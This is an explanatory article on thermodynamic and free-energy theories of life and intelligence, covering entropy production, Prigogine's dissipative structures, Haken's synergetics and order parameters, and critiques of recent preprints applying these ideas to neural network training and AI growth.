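# Thermodynamic and free-energy theories of life and intelligence, and what they say about AI

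## Entropy, free energy and order in driven systems

Thermodynamic and free-energy theories of life and intelligence are attempts to explain how organised systems form and last, using the physics of heat and the mathematics of probability. Much of the field goes back to four people. The chemist Ilya Prigogine studied patterns that exist only while energy or matter flows through them. The physicist Hermann Haken, who began with the laser, described how a few collective variables come to govern many parts. The physicist Jeremy England proposed that matter under an external drive tends, in certain conditions, to reach states whose formation dissipated a lot of energy. The neuroscientist Karl Friston claims that anything that has a boundary and persists can be described as minimising a quantity called variational free energy. Researchers now apply these ideas to language models and artificial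 agents, and some use them to forecast how AI will develop.

### Schrödinger's question

An inanimate object left to itself soon reaches thermodynamic equilibrium, a state in which nothing observable happens any more. Friction stops its motion, its temperature evens out, and its chemicals finish reacting. In *What is Life?*, Schrödinger (1944) asked how an organism avoids this state for so long. This is a puzzle because the second law of thermodynamics says that the entropy of a system cut off from its surroundings never decreases.

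The entropy a body gains when heated can be measured by heating it in small reversible steps, dividing the heat added at each step by the absolute temperature, and adding up the results. Ludwig Boltzmann gave entropy a statistical meaning with the formula S = k ln W, where S is entropy, W is the number of microscopic arrangements that would look the same from outside, and k is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Sugar spread through a glass of water has higher entropy than sugar in a lump because its molecules can be arranged in more ways.

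Schrödinger proposed that organisms live on "negative entropy". He argued that food matters for its order, which the body takes in and returns in a degraded form. He ruled out its atoms, since one nitrogen atom is as good as another, and its energy, since an adult's energy content stays the same from day to day. After other physicists objected, he added a note to the chapter saying that he would have discussed free energy instead if he had been writing only for them. He also accepted a point from the physicist F. Simon. A lump of coal, together with the oxygen to burn it, is extremely well ordered in the physicist's sense, yet nobody can eat it. The energy content of food does matter, and the heat that a body gives off is essential because it carries away the entropy that living produces.

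### The entropy balance

The corrected answer fits in one line:

dS = dₑS + dᵢS, with dᵢS ≥ 0.

The change in a system's entropy, dS, is the sum of two terms. The exchange term, dₑS, is the entropy that crosses the system's boundary, and it can be positive or negative. The production term, dᵢS, is the entropy that irreversible processes such as friction, mixing or chemical reactions create inside the system, and under the second law it can't be negative. The system's entropy can still fall if more entropy leaves than these processes create.

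An isolated system exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings, so dₑS is zero and its entropy can only rise or stay constant. A closed system exchanges energy but not matter. The Earth is nearly closed, receiving sunlight and emitting infrared radiation. An open system, such as any organism, exchanges both energy and matter.

A resting person gives off about 100 watts of heat. At a temperature of roughly 300 kelvin, this heat carries away entropy at a rate of 100/300, or about 0.33 watts per kelvin. If the person's own entropy stays constant, metabolism must create entropy at the same rate, leaving aside the small amounts carried by breath and food. Over a day this is about 29,000 joules per kelvin, roughly the entropy that 24 kilograms of ice gain when melting.

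*Continuous Monitoring of Entropy Production and Entropy Flow in Humans Exercising* (Brodeur, Notley and colleagues, 2023) calculates this balance using data from 11 middle-aged men who sat and cycled in a ventilated chamber at 35 °C. At rest, the men produced entropy at 0.18 watts per kelvin for each square metre of skin. For a whole body with about two square metres of skin, that is 0.36 watts per kelvin, close to the rough figure above. When the men began to cycle, entropy production jumped immediately but the outflow rose slowly, so entropy built up in the body. When they stopped, the outflow stayed high for a while and dS turned negative, although dᵢS never did. The researchers computed these rates by dividing heat flows by temperatures, so the results illustrate the balance but do not test it. They found only one earlier set of human measurements for comparison.

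### Steady states and entropy production

A cup of water that has stood in a room all day keeps a constant temperature, and a resting person nearly does too. The water is in equilibrium, and nothing flows through it. The person is in a nonequilibrium steady state, which means that their overall condition stays the same while energy and matter pass through them. A person sealed off from their surroundings would die, whereas the water would stay as it was.

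Suppose a metal rod carries 12 watts of heat from a block at 400 kelvin to a block at 300 kelvin. Entropy enters the rod at 12/400 = 0.03 watts per kelvin and leaves at 12/300 = 0.04 watts per kelvin. The rod's state is not changing, so conduction inside it must create the additional 0.01 watts per kelvin. Multiplying the heat flow by the difference in inverse temperature that drives it, 12 × (1/300 − 1/400), gives the same figure.

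This is the general recipe. Entropy production, usually written σ, is a sum of flows times forces:

σ = J₁X₁ + J₂X₂ + …

Each J is a flow, for instance of heat, electric charge or a dissolved substance, or the rate of a chemical reaction. Each X is the force that drives it, such as a difference in inverse temperature for heat or a voltage divided by temperature for charge. At equilibrium every force and every flow is zero. Close to equilibrium the flows grow in proportion to the forces, so doubling a force that acts alone quadruples the entropy production. Further from equilibrium this proportionality fails, and so does much of the simple theory. The calculation assumes that each small region of the system is near enough to equilibrium to have its own temperature.

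Producing entropy wastes energy that could have done work. An ideal engine running between the same two blocks could have turned a quarter of the 12 watts, or 3 watts, into work. The rod does no work, so all 3 watts are lost. This loss, which physicists call dissipation, equals σ multiplied by the 300 kelvin of the cooler block. Some patterns exist only because of dissipation, and Prigogine named them dissipative structures. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (1977) on his chemistry prize, order tends to break down near equilibrium, but far from equilibrium it can last and new structures can form.

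### Surprisal and divergence, with a coin

The other half of the vocabulary comes from information theory and concerns probabilities, whether or not heat is involved. The preprint *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2025) sets out the standard definitions, which a coin toss can illustrate.

The surprisal of an event is the negative logarithm of its probability, −ln p. Natural logarithms give surprisal in nats, and base-2 logarithms give it in bits. For a fair coin, heads and tails each have a surprisal of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If a bent coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads has a surprisal of about 0.11 nats and tails about 2.30.

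Shannon entropy is the average surprisal. For the fair coin it is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two outcomes. For the bent coin it is lower, 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.33 nats, because most tosses turn out as expected.

Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL[q ‖ p] = Σ q ln(q/p).

Someone who mistakes the bent coin for a fair one has an average surprisal of 0.69 nats a toss, while someone who knows the true odds averages 0.33. The difference, 0.37 nats after rounding, is the divergence of the true odds from the believed ones. Divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. It is also asymmetric, since mistaking a fair coin for this bent one gives a divergence of 0.51 nats a toss. In machine learning, the common cross-entropy loss is the average surprisal of the training data under the model,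 so lowering it lowers the divergence of the data from the model.

### Two quantities called free energy

Thermodynamic free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work at a fixed temperature. In the form that Hermann von Helmholtz gave it,

F = U − TS,

where U is the internal energy, T the temperature and S the entropy. The unit is the joule. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, explain the subtraction with a box of gas. If all the molecules moved to the left together, they could drive a turbine; if the same energy is spread over random motion, only part of it can become work. Free energy can fall while energy stays put. When a mole of ideal gas at 300 kelvin slowly doubles its volume against a piston, its energy does not change, but its free energy drops by about 1,700 joules, and that is the most work the piston can deliver.

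Variational free energy belongs to a different setting. Someone has a generative model, that is, a joint probability distribution p(o, s) over observations o and their hidden causes s. They observe o and hold some guess q(s) about the cause. Then

F = −ln p(o) + KL[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)],

where p(s|o) is the correct belief about the cause once o is known. The divergence cannot be negative, so F is never smaller than the surprisal of the observation.

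Someone draws a coin blindly from a bag holding the fair coin and the bent one, tosses it and gets heads. The probability of heads was 0.7, so the surprisal is 0.357 nats. The correct belief is now 64 per cent that the coin is the bent one. A person who stays at 50 per cent has a variational free energy, F, of 0.399 nats. As the guess moves towards 64 per cent, F falls to its minimum, which is the surprisal of 0.357. With two coins, it is simpler to calculate the correct belief directly. A realistic model has far too many hidden causes to sum over, and F is useful there because, as Gottwald and Braun point out, one can compute it without knowing the correct belief in advance.

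F shares the name "free energy" with the thermodynamic quantity because it can be rearranged as the average of −ln p(o, s) under the guess, minus the Shannon entropy of the guess. If we call −ln p(o, s) an "energy", this has the form U − TS with the temperature set to one. Friston and colleagues write in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) that this form "licences the name free energy". The usage is older than Friston's theory. In *A View of the EM Algorithm*, Neal and Hinton used a function that "resembles negative free energy" to analyse a standard method for fitting models with unobserved variables. Hinton and others had already named a neural network the Helmholtz machine because of the same likeness.

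The two quantities are directly related in one case. If q and p are both distributions over the physical states of a system in contact with a heat bath, and p is the equilibrium distribution, then q has more thermodynamic free energy than p by exactly kT × KL[q ‖ p]. In the gas example, each molecule is certain to be in the left half of the final volume before the piston moves, and equally likely to be in either half at equilibrium. The divergence is therefore ln 2 per molecule, as for a coin, and multiplying by kT and the number of molecules in a mole gives the same 1,700 joules. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit, kT ln 2, has the same origin. This conversion to joules works only because the probabilities describe the physical state of the gas, so it does not apply to the probabilities of which coin came out of a bag.

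Readers have often confused thermodynamic with variational free energy, and Kenny partly blames Friston, whose early writings, he says, frequently conflate the two. Friston's later *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) separates them, treating thermodynamic free energy as a property of an ensemble of systems and variational free energy as a property of a single system. It also derives a proportionality between a single system's variational free energy and its thermodynamic potential at a nonequilibrium steady state. *Brain activity and cognition* (2015) suggests that the two free energies rise and fall together in the brain, since a novel situation brings both high surprisal and increased blood flow. This is a conjecture about how brains use energy. It does not follow from the mathematics, and testing it would require measuring both quantities. In *The “Free Energy Principle”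 Is a Misnomer*, a blog post that also promotes his own theory, Ji (2026) notes that a cell with a perfect model of its world but no chemical fuel is dead, and proposes renaming the principle.

### Description, constraint and prediction

Many disputes over these theories are about what kind of claim is being made. Some claims are descriptions, which restate what happens in other terms. Any probability distribution, for example, can be rewritten with an "energy" equal to −ln p. The bent coin then has a low-energy side, heads, and a high-energy side, tails. Any coin can be described this way, so no series of tosses could count against the description. Descriptions can still be useful, as variational free energy is in computation. Gottwald and Braun make a related distinction between "as if" models, which reproduce an agent's behaviour, and process models, which are meant to represent how the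 agent actually reasons. They also compare saying that a distribution minimises variational free energy to saying that a number minimises its squared distance from some reference value. How informative either statement is depends on who chose the reference and whether they chose it before looking at the data.

Under the second law, a person can't keep the same temperature and composition for weeks without shedding entropy, but the law doesn't determine whether they sleep, run or write a book.

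Only a prediction specifies which permitted outcome will occur, so only a prediction can be wrong about that. The second law determines that heat flows through the rod from the hot block to the cold one, but not that it flows at 12 watts rather than 2 or 200. Calculating the rate requires the rod's dimensions and the metal's measured conductivity. A forecast about organisms or machines likewise requires facts about them that the second law does not supply.

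## Prigogine: order sustained by dissipation

The second law rules out some outcomes but still allows many. Ilya Prigogine spent much of his career looking for another thermodynamic rule that would identify the state a driven system settles into. He found one for systems close to equilibrium, then tried with his colleagues in Brussels to extend it to systems far from equilibrium.

In *Dissipative Structures*, a chapter of their thermodynamics textbook, Kondepudi and Prigogine (2015) stress that the same processes can have opposite effects. Diffusion and chemical reactions even out differences in an isolated system, but they can create and maintain a pattern when the flow of energy or matter is strong enough.

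### Minimum entropy production near equilibrium

Prigogine formulated his theorem of minimum entropy production in 1945, according to the encyclopedia entry *Prigogine, Ilya*. It applies, for example, to a mixture of two gases between a warm plate and a cool one. Heat flows across the gap, and in most mixtures this also pushes one of the gases towards one plate, so a difference in concentration builds up. Let J₁ be the flow of heat and X₁ the force that drives it, and let J₂ and X₂ be the flow of gas and its force. Close to equilibrium, each flow is a sum of terms proportional to the two forces:

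J₁ = L₁₁X₁ + L₁₂X₂

J₂ = L₁₂X₁ + L₂₂X₂

The same coefficient, L₁₂, appears in both lines because of a symmetry that the chemist Lars Onsager proved in 1931. Multiplying each flow by its force and adding gives the entropy production:

σ = L₁₁X₁² + 2L₁₂X₁X₂ + L₂₂X₂².

The plates hold X₁ fixed, while X₂ changes as the gas moves. The slope of σ with respect to X₂ is 2L₁₂X₁ + 2L₂₂X₂, which equals 2J₂. Entropy production is therefore lowest when the flow of gas is zero. This is also the steady state, since the concentrations then stop changing.

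If L₁₁ = 2, L₁₂ = L₂₂ = 1 and X₁ = 1, then σ = 2 + 2X₂ + X₂². At first the gases are evenly mixed, so X₂ is 0 and σ is 2. Gas then flows and builds up an opposing force until X₂ reaches −1, where J₂ is zero and σ has fallen to 1. If something disturbs the concentrations, σ rises above 1 and then falls back to 1.

The proof assumes that the coefficients are constant. If they change with the forces, the slope of σ gains extra terms and no longer equals 2J₂, so the minimum and the steady state need not coincide. A chemical reaction stays in this linear regime, with its rate proportional to its force, only if the free energy it releases is well below about 2.5 kilojoules per mole at room temperature. Splitting ATP, the molecule that powers most work in a cell, releases about 50 kilojoules per mole. Much of the chemistry of living organisms therefore lies well outside the theorem's range, although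 Prigogine noted its significance for them.

### Stability far from equilibrium

Prigogine and his colleague Paul Glansdorff proposed two results for the nonlinear regime. Their evolution criterion concerns a system that changes while its surroundings stay fixed:

J₁ dX₁/dt + J₂ dX₂/dt + … ≤ 0.

This sum is the part of the change in σ that comes from changing forces. *Extended Local-Equilibrium Thermodynamics from Chemical Jump Processes* (2026) points out that σ itself need not fall, because the part that comes from changing flows can have either sign. In the linear regime the two parts are equal, so the minimum theorem holds.

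The Glansdorff–Prigogine stability criterion tests whether a steady state is stable. A small disturbance changes the flows and forces by δJ and δX, and the state is stable if the sum δJ₁δX₁ + δJ₂δX₂ + … is positive for every such disturbance. This is because the second-order part of the resulting entropy change, δ²S, is always negative, and a positive sum means that it is rising towards zero, so the disturbance is dying away.

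Ordinary reactions add positive terms, because more of a reactant increases both the force and the rate. In autocatalysis, a substance speeds up its own production, so more of it raises the rate but lowers the force. The product of these two changes is negative, so the steady state may become unstable.

Convection is another source of instability, and it produces perhaps the best-known dissipative structure, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release*. When a plate gently warms a thin layer of liquid from below, heat moves through the liquid by conduction and the liquid stays still. Above a certain temperature difference between the bottom and top, warm liquid rises, cool liquid sinks, and the layer divides into regular cells that disappear when the heating stops. Lord Rayleigh calculated a threshold for this in 1916 from the equations of fluid motion, decades before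 Glansdorff and Prigogine's criteria.

Kondepudi and Prigogine illustrate what happens at such a threshold with one equation:

dα/dt = λα − α³.

For convection, α could stand for the speed of the circulation, with its sign showing the direction, and λ for how far the heating exceeds the threshold. When λ is negative, any circulation dies away. When λ is positive, α = 0 is unstable and there are two stable states, α = +√λ and α = −√λ. A chance fluctuation determines which one the system reaches. Prigogine called this "order through fluctuations".

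### The Brusselator

In 1968 Prigogine and René Lefever published a model of an oscillating chemical reaction, later nicknamed the Brusselator after Brussels. It has four steps:

A → X

B + X → Y + D

2X + Y → 3X

X → E

An outside supply keeps A and B constant, and D and E leave as they form. X is autocatalytic, since two molecules of X turn a molecule of Y into another X. If the letters also stand for concentrations and every rate constant is one, then

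dX/dt = A − (B + 1)X + X²Y

dY/dt = BX − X²Y.

Nothing changes when X = A and Y = B/A. To test this steady state, let x and y be small departures from it and ignore their squares and products:

dx/dt = (B − 1)x + A²y

dy/dt = −Bx − A²y.

The coefficient of x in the first line and the coefficient of y in the second add up to B − 1 − A². Because the determinant of the four coefficients, A², is always positive, the departures grow if this sum is positive. Oscillation therefore begins when B is greater than 1 + A².

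With A = 1, the threshold is B = 2. Just above it, the concentrations cycle about once every 6.3 units of time. While X is scarce, Y builds up. Once X starts to increase, it converts Y into more X ever faster until little Y remains, and then X drains away as E. If the two substances also diffuse at different enough speeds, the model can form a stationary pattern in space, by a mechanism Alan Turing described in 1952.

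This calculation uses only the reaction rates, not entropy. The model leaves out the reverse reactions, so the standard formula for entropy production, which contains the logarithm of the forward rate divided by the reverse rate, would give an infinite value.

Thermodynamics did help to settle whether chemical reactions can oscillate. When the Soviet chemist Boris Belousov reported an oscillating reaction in 1958, many chemists doubted it because they believed that thermodynamics forbade oscillations. Kondepudi and Prigogine explain that a reaction can oscillate around a state far from equilibrium, though not around equilibrium itself. After this became clear, researchers took up Belousov's work and that of Anatol Zhabotinsky. In one version of their reaction, the liquid alternates between colourless and yellow.

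### What Prigogine claimed for life

Prigogine thought irreversible processes were essential to living things. His essay *Order Through Fluctuation* treats dissipative structures as giant fluctuations and extends the idea to biological aggregation and animal societies. His former student Grégoire Nicolis went further and described life and its absence, with some qualification, as two states of matter separated by a chemical instability.

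The textbook is more cautious. One of its main examples is that proteins use almost exclusively left-handed amino acids, although ordinary chemistry makes the left- and right-handed forms equally readily. At equilibrium their amounts would be equal. Kondepudi and Prigogine adapt a 1953 model by F. C. Frank in which each form catalyses its own production and the two forms remove each other by pairing. Above a critical supply of ingredients, the equal mixture becomes unstable and one form takes over. They estimate that a bias of one part in 10¹⁷, due to a slight asymmetry in the forces of nature, could determine which form takes over within 10,000 to 100,000 years if the autocatalysis is fast enough. They add that no experiment shows how such autocatalysis could have arisen before life, and that the one-handedness of life's molecules "remains to be explained".

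When a driven system forms a new pattern, its dissipation can rise or fall. In this model, the lopsided state above the critical point produces less entropy than an equal mixture would with the same supply. Convection between plates at fixed temperatures produces more entropy than conduction alone, because it carries more heat. Kondepudi and Prigogine state that "there are no general extremum principles" for predicting where a system far from equilibrium will go.

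### Objections and replies

In 1974 Joel Keizer and Ronald Fox compared the stability criterion with exact solutions of rate equations and found that the two disagreed. They concluded that δ²S is probably relevant to stability only close to equilibrium. Glansdorff, Nicolis and Prigogine replied in *The Thermodynamic Stability Theory of Non-Equilibrium States* (1974) that Keizer and Fox had misunderstood their work. The argument resumed in 1979 over whether δ²S is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that can be used to prove a state is stable because it changes in only one direction as a disturbance dies away. Nicolis and Prigogine maintained that it is, but Fox disagreed in *The "Excess Entropy" around Nonequilibrum Steady States* (1980).

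For the Brusselator in a dilute solution with A = 1, the sum that the criterion tests is (1 − B)x² + y²/B, leaving out the gas constant. This sum is positive for every disturbance only if B is no greater than 1, but the steady state remains stable until B reaches 2. The criterion is therefore sufficient for stability but not necessary. *The Coordinate Reaction Model* (2021) makes the same point and uses the rate equations to determine whether a state is stable.

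Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, raised a broader objection in 1975. He showed that even a linear electrical circuit with only one steady state need not settle where entropy production is lowest. For example, when a 10-volt battery is connected in series with a 5-ohm resistor and a coil, the current climbs from zero to 2 amperes, and the heat from the resistor climbs from zero to 20 watts. The steady state therefore dissipates more than any state on the way to it. The theorem's proof doesn't cover this case because the coil gives the current a kind of inertia.

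Landauer also considered systems with two stable states, like two valleys with a ridge between them. At equilibrium, the shape and depth of the valleys determine how much time a randomly jostled particle spends in each. Heating part of the slope between the left valley and the ridge helps particles cross from the left, so more of them end up on the right, even though nothing has changed near the bottom of either valley. Which state is more probable therefore depends on the kinetics along the path between them, and no quantity calculated only near the two states, including entropy production, can determine it. This is a serious problem for any theory that uses dissipation to rank the possible futures of a driven system. In *Stability in the dissipative steady state* (1978), Landauer accepted that driven systems have many analogies with equilibrium, but added that noise influences them more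 strongly.

Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate in physics, and Daniel Stein doubted in 1987 that any theory of dissipative structures existed. Cosma Shalizi quotes their essay in his online notebook *Dissipative structures* (1997). When a magnet or a crystal forms at equilibrium, its parts become correlated over long distances, which makes the whole rigid and durable. Anderson and Stein saw nothing comparable in convection cells and vortices, which they considered unstable and transitory, and they concluded that speculation about such structures could not yet help to explain life. Their criticism of the theory has held up better than their doubt that stable dissipative structures exist, since chemists first produced lasting Turing patterns in 1990, in a gel that they kept supplied with fresh reactants.

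Shalizi also cites the biologist Arthur Winfree, who found that the Belousov–Zhabotinsky mixture can rest in a stable uniform state until something disturbs it. This conflicts with Prigogine's theory, in which patterns form when the uniform state becomes unstable. Winfree's result probably depends on the recipe, since the one in Kondepudi and Prigogine's textbook begins to oscillate by itself. In *Ilya Prigogine* (last updated in 2025), Shalizi praises the early work near equilibrium but says that the later theory is of no use in studying real patterns. He counts four graphs of real data in almost 500 pages of Nicolis and Prigogine's 1977 book, and no comparison of a model with an experiment. In *Dissipative delusions* (2024), the network scientist Petter Holme argues that a dissipative structure is by definition a pattern that has emerged, so the name can't explain how it emerged. He adds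 that nonequilibrium conditions can lead to disorder as well as order.

Prigogine's collaborators and students continued to defend the larger claims. Glansdorff (1987) called the stability and evolution criteria "a most remarkable development indeed" and thought they applied to living systems. Kondepudi, Petrosky and Pojman (2017), in *Dissipative structures and irreversibility in nature*, written for the centenary of Prigogine's birth, credit irreversible processes with creating complex structures and life itself. Neither text contains a reply to Landauer. The textbook's position is easier to defend, because it holds that thermodynamics establishes that lasting order of this kind needs a flow through the system, while the kinetics of each system determine which pattern forms and when.

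### AI as a dissipative structure

Two 2026 preprints, neither peer-reviewed, apply Prigogine's term to AI. One way to judge them is by whether removing the term would change any of their predictions about what we would observe.

*Dissipative Learning* (Caraffa, 2026) proposes that a neural network in training meets Prigogine's conditions because data flows in, the network's internal settings (its weights) become ordered, its responses are nonlinear, and regularisation exports entropy. Regularisation means techniques that stop a network from memorising its training examples, such as weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Caraffa writes that the structure collapses if the flow stops. This is true in the sense that weight decay without data would shrink the weights towards zero, though the ordinary formula for weight decay gives the same result without thermodynamics.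 But if someone switches the computer off, the saved weights stay as they are, whereas a convection cell vanishes when the heating stops.

The paper's main theorem is that, under three assumptions, the best regularisation measures changes in a network's beliefs by a statistical distance called the Fisher–Rao distance. Researchers could test this by comparing networks trained this way with networks that use ordinary weight decay, but the experiment would be the same whether or not they called training dissipative. One of the assumptions also fits the word "dissipative" poorly, because it requires learning to proceed slowly enough to stay close to equilibrium, while dissipative structures form far from it. Caraffa acknowledges that he offers no benchmarks or performance predictions. He estimates the minimum heat from erasing information at about 10⁻¹² joules per training step, which he considers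 negligible.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call intelligence itself a dissipative structure and warn that waste heat from computing could overload the Earth. The electricity a data centre uses does end up as heat, but this follows from the conservation of energy, and an electric heater of the same power would warm the planet just as much. Humanity currently uses roughly 20 terawatts, a small fraction of the 120,000 terawatts or so of sunlight that the Earth absorbs. Zhu and Zhu sketch four possible paths for global heat output, but they give no figure for the limit they fear and don't fit their curves to measurements.

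The label matters more when Zhu and Zhu argue against halting the growth of AI. They write that open systems naturally evolve to maximise the dissipation of energy, and that stopping this development would be "fundamentally contradictory to the nature of life". Prigogine's theory contains no such law, and in his own model of left- and right-handed molecules the new pattern lowers dissipation. People could test the claim if it specified how fast computing must grow, or which attempts to restrain it must fail, but it specifies neither. Zhu and Zhu also recommend that society keep its total heat output at or below a fixed baseline, which assumes that people can choose not to maximise dissipation.

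## Haken: a few variables that govern many

If the kinetics of each system determine which pattern forms, describing a system with billions of parts could take billions of equations. Haken showed that a few equations often suffice near the threshold where a new pattern appears. He called the study of such systems synergetics.

### The laser and the slaving principle

Haken helped found laser theory in the 1960s. A laser holds atoms between two mirrors while an outside source pumps energy into them. If the pump is weak, the atoms emit light independently, as in a lamp. Above a certain pump strength, they emit in step and the light forms a single regular wave. Haken and his doctoral student Robert Graham showed in 1970 that this change resembles a phase transition, according to the bookseller Lavoisier's description of a Haken biography (2015). Haken's 1975 review, *Cooperative phenomena in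 systems far from thermal equilibrium and in nonphysical systems*, extended the comparison to fluids, chemical oscillations, networks of neurons and social groups.

The strength of the light wave is the laser's order parameter, a collective variable whose value describes the pattern formed by many parts. Let q be this strength, and let s be the shortfall in energised atoms that the wave causes by drawing on them. A simplified model is

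dq/dt = λq − aqs

ds/dt = −γs + bq².

A weak wave grows at the rate λ, which is negative below the threshold and positive above it. The wave uses up energised atoms in proportion to q², and the shortfall slows the wave's growth. The pump makes up the shortfall at the rate γ.

If γ is much larger than λ, s adjusts almost immediately whenever q changes. We can then set ds/dt to zero, which gives s ≈ bq²/γ. Putting this into the first line leaves a single equation:

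dq/dt = λq − (ab/γ)q³.

This has the same form as Kondepudi and Prigogine's equation for the onset of convection. A real laser has an enormous number of fast variables, but each can be written in terms of q in a similar way. Haken called this the slaving principle. In turn, s limits the growth of q. Haken (2017) calls this mutual influence "circular causality" and lists it among his basic concepts in *What Can Synergetics Contribute to Embodied Aesthetics?*

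With λ = 0.1, γ = 10 and a = b = 1, the equation becomes dq/dt = 0.1q − 0.1q³. The wave grows until q = 1, where s = 0.1. In this equation, a small disturbance to q then dies away at a rate of 0.2. The rate in the original pair of equations is 0.204, so the shortcut is off by about 2%.

The shortcut fails if the atoms recover slowly. With γ = 0.1, q and s oscillate before settling, which a single equation of this kind cannot reproduce. In this model, they oscillate whenever γ is less than 8λ. Since λ is zero at the threshold, the shortcut always works close enough to it, but may fail further away. Many solid-state lasers do oscillate when they turn on, because their atoms recover slowly.

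### Two fingers and a metronome

In the best-known test of synergetics outside physics, people wag both index fingers. In phase, the fingers move inwards together and then outwards together. In antiphase, they both move left and then both move right. The neuroscientist J. A. Scott Kelso found that people who start in antiphase and speed up switch abruptly to moving in phase. People who start in phase do not switch, and those who have switched stay in phase when they slow down again.

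Haken, Kelso and Bunz (1985), in *A theoretical model of phase transitions in human hand movements*, explained these findings using one variable, the relative phase φ, which is 0 in phase and π in antiphase:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ.

Here a and b are new constants, and the model assumes that b/a falls as the fingers speed up. If φ is a small distance ε from π, then dε/dt = (a − 4b)ε. So ε shrinks when b/a is greater than 1/4 and grows when b/a is less than 1/4, which makes the antiphase pattern unstable once b/a falls below 1/4. Near φ = 0, dε/dt = −(a + 4b)ε, which always brings the fingers back in phase, so people do not switch in the other direction.

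The model also predicts that the antiphase movement will recover more slowly from disturbances and become more erratic as the switch approaches. A disturbance takes a time of about 1/(4b − a) to die away. With a = 1, this is 1 unit of time when b is 0.5, 5 units when b is 0.3 and 25 when b is 0.26. The variance of φ under constant random noise grows in the same proportion. There would be no reason to expect either effect if the brain simply replaced one stored movement program with another at a certain speed.

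Kelso, John Scholz and Gregor Schöner tested both predictions in 1986 and 1987. Participants kept time with a metronome as it sped up, and the experimenters told them not to resist if the pattern began to change. In a later version of the task, the metronome started at 1.4 cycles a second and rose by 0.2 every ten cycles until it reached 3. To measure recovery, the researchers disturbed the movement and timed how long the pattern took to return. Zanone and Kelso report in *Evolution of Behavioral Attractors With Learning* (1992) that these and related experiments confirmed the larger fluctuations, the slower recovery and the predicted distribution of switching times. Kelso, Scholz and Schöner also found, in *Dynamics governs switching among patterns of coordination in biological movement* (1988), that the time people took to switch on purpose closely matched the theory.

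The same signs appear in other tasks. In one experiment, people moved a wrist and elbow together at a constant 1.25 cycles a second while turning the forearm in nine steps of 20 degrees. Fluctuations and recovery times grew before the pattern switched, even though posture was changing rather than speed. Wallenstein, Kelso and Bressler (1995) recorded brain activity with 61 electrodes while people who had been moving between beats slipped into moving on the beat. Before the switch, fluctuations in relative phase rose in both the movements and the brain signals.

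*Movement coordination* (2009), an encyclopedia article by Armin Fuchs and Kelso, calls this probably the most extensively tested quantitative model of human movement. Kelso helped create the model, so the judgement is not independent, but few applications of synergetics have made predictions this specific. The experiments support the idea that antiphase gradually loses stability better than they support the particular sine terms, because many other equations would produce the same warning signs.

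Intention also matters, since people told to hold the antiphase pattern can keep it up at speeds where they would otherwise switch. In *The motionable mind*, Kelso (2025) suggests that intention changes the size of the random fluctuations, and argues that this avoids adding a parameter to the model. But if the noise can vary with the instruction, the model can be fitted to almost any delay in switching after the fact. To predict the delay, someone would have to measure the noise first.

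Haken could derive the laser's order parameter from equations for light and atoms, but nobody has such equations for all the muscles and neurons that move a finger. Kelso, Ding and Schöner (1992), in *Dynamic Pattern Formation*, therefore recommend looking for order parameters experimentally, near a switch from one pattern to another, where the variable that distinguishes them is easiest to identify. They also doubt that living things always have the separate timescales that slaving requires. A neuron combines its inputs over about 10 milliseconds, and a whole-body reaction can take only about 100 milliseconds.

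### The synergetic computer

In the late 1980s Haken applied the same mathematics to pattern recognition, in work that Kelso counts among their collaborations. Each stored image, such as a face, has an order parameter ξ that measures how strongly it is present in the picture shown. With two stored images,

dξ₁/dt = ξ₁[λ − Cξ₁² − (B + C)ξ₂²],

and the equation for ξ₂ is the same with the subscripts exchanged. The constant λ makes both grow, C limits their size, and B makes them compete. Suppose all three constants are 1 and a blurred photograph gives starting values of 0.6 and 0.5. Both numbers grow at first, but ξ₁ pulls ahead and ends at 1 while ξ₂ falls to 0. The computer then displays the first face in full.

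The only stable states in Haken's system are the stored images and their negatives. This was an advantage over the associative memory that the physicist John Hopfield introduced in 1982, a neural network that can settle into a mixture of stored images.

But if λ is the same for every image, the system always settles on the image with the largest starting value, so a programmer could compare the starting values and skip the dynamics. Those values are weighted sums of pixels, so the system needs separate processing to recognise a face that has moved or turned, and it does not learn useful features for itself. Neural networks with many layers can learn such features from examples, and they, rather than the synergetic computer, became the basis of modern image recognition and language models.

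### Order parameters in neural network training

Neural networks sometimes change abruptly during training, and researchers have looked for order parameters that would explain why. A common example is grokking, in which a small network learning a task such as addition on a clock face soon gets every training example right but does no better than chance on new ones. Thousands of training steps later, its accuracy on new examples jumps to nearly 100 per cent. Most recent work on grokking is in unreviewed preprints.

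In one simple kind of network, the collective variables follow directly from the equations. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (2013) studies networks that only multiply and add. From certain starting weights, learning separates into independent modes, each of which corresponds to one pattern in the training data. If a mode has strength s and the network has learned an amount u of it, then in suitable units

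du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Starting from u = 0.000001, the network learns half of a mode of strength 2 after 3.6 units of time, and half of a mode of strength 1 after 6.9. Each learning curve stays almost flat for a long time and then rises steeply. The strengths come from the data, so anyone can calculate the timing before training starts. The modes resemble order parameters, but they come from the choice of starting weights and do not require the system to be near an instability.

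Ordinary networks are nonlinear, and researchers usually have to propose an order parameter and then test it. A sudden jump in a score is weak evidence of a transition. Suppose a model must get ten digits right to earn a mark. As its accuracy on each digit rises from 50 to 90 per cent, its chance of earning the mark rises from 0.1 to 35 per cent, so steady improvement can look like a sudden jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends reserving the term "phase transition" for cases where a measurable statistic changes more sharply as the network, data or computing power grows. It adds that a convincing order parameter should differ from the accuracy it is meant to explain.

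*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) comes closer to this standard by comparing networks of eight sizes. It tracks D, a measure of how bursts of change spread through the gradient, which training uses to adjust each weight. D rises above 1 as the networks begin to generalise. In *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026), D already differs between runs about 100 to 200 passes through the training data before grokking occurs.

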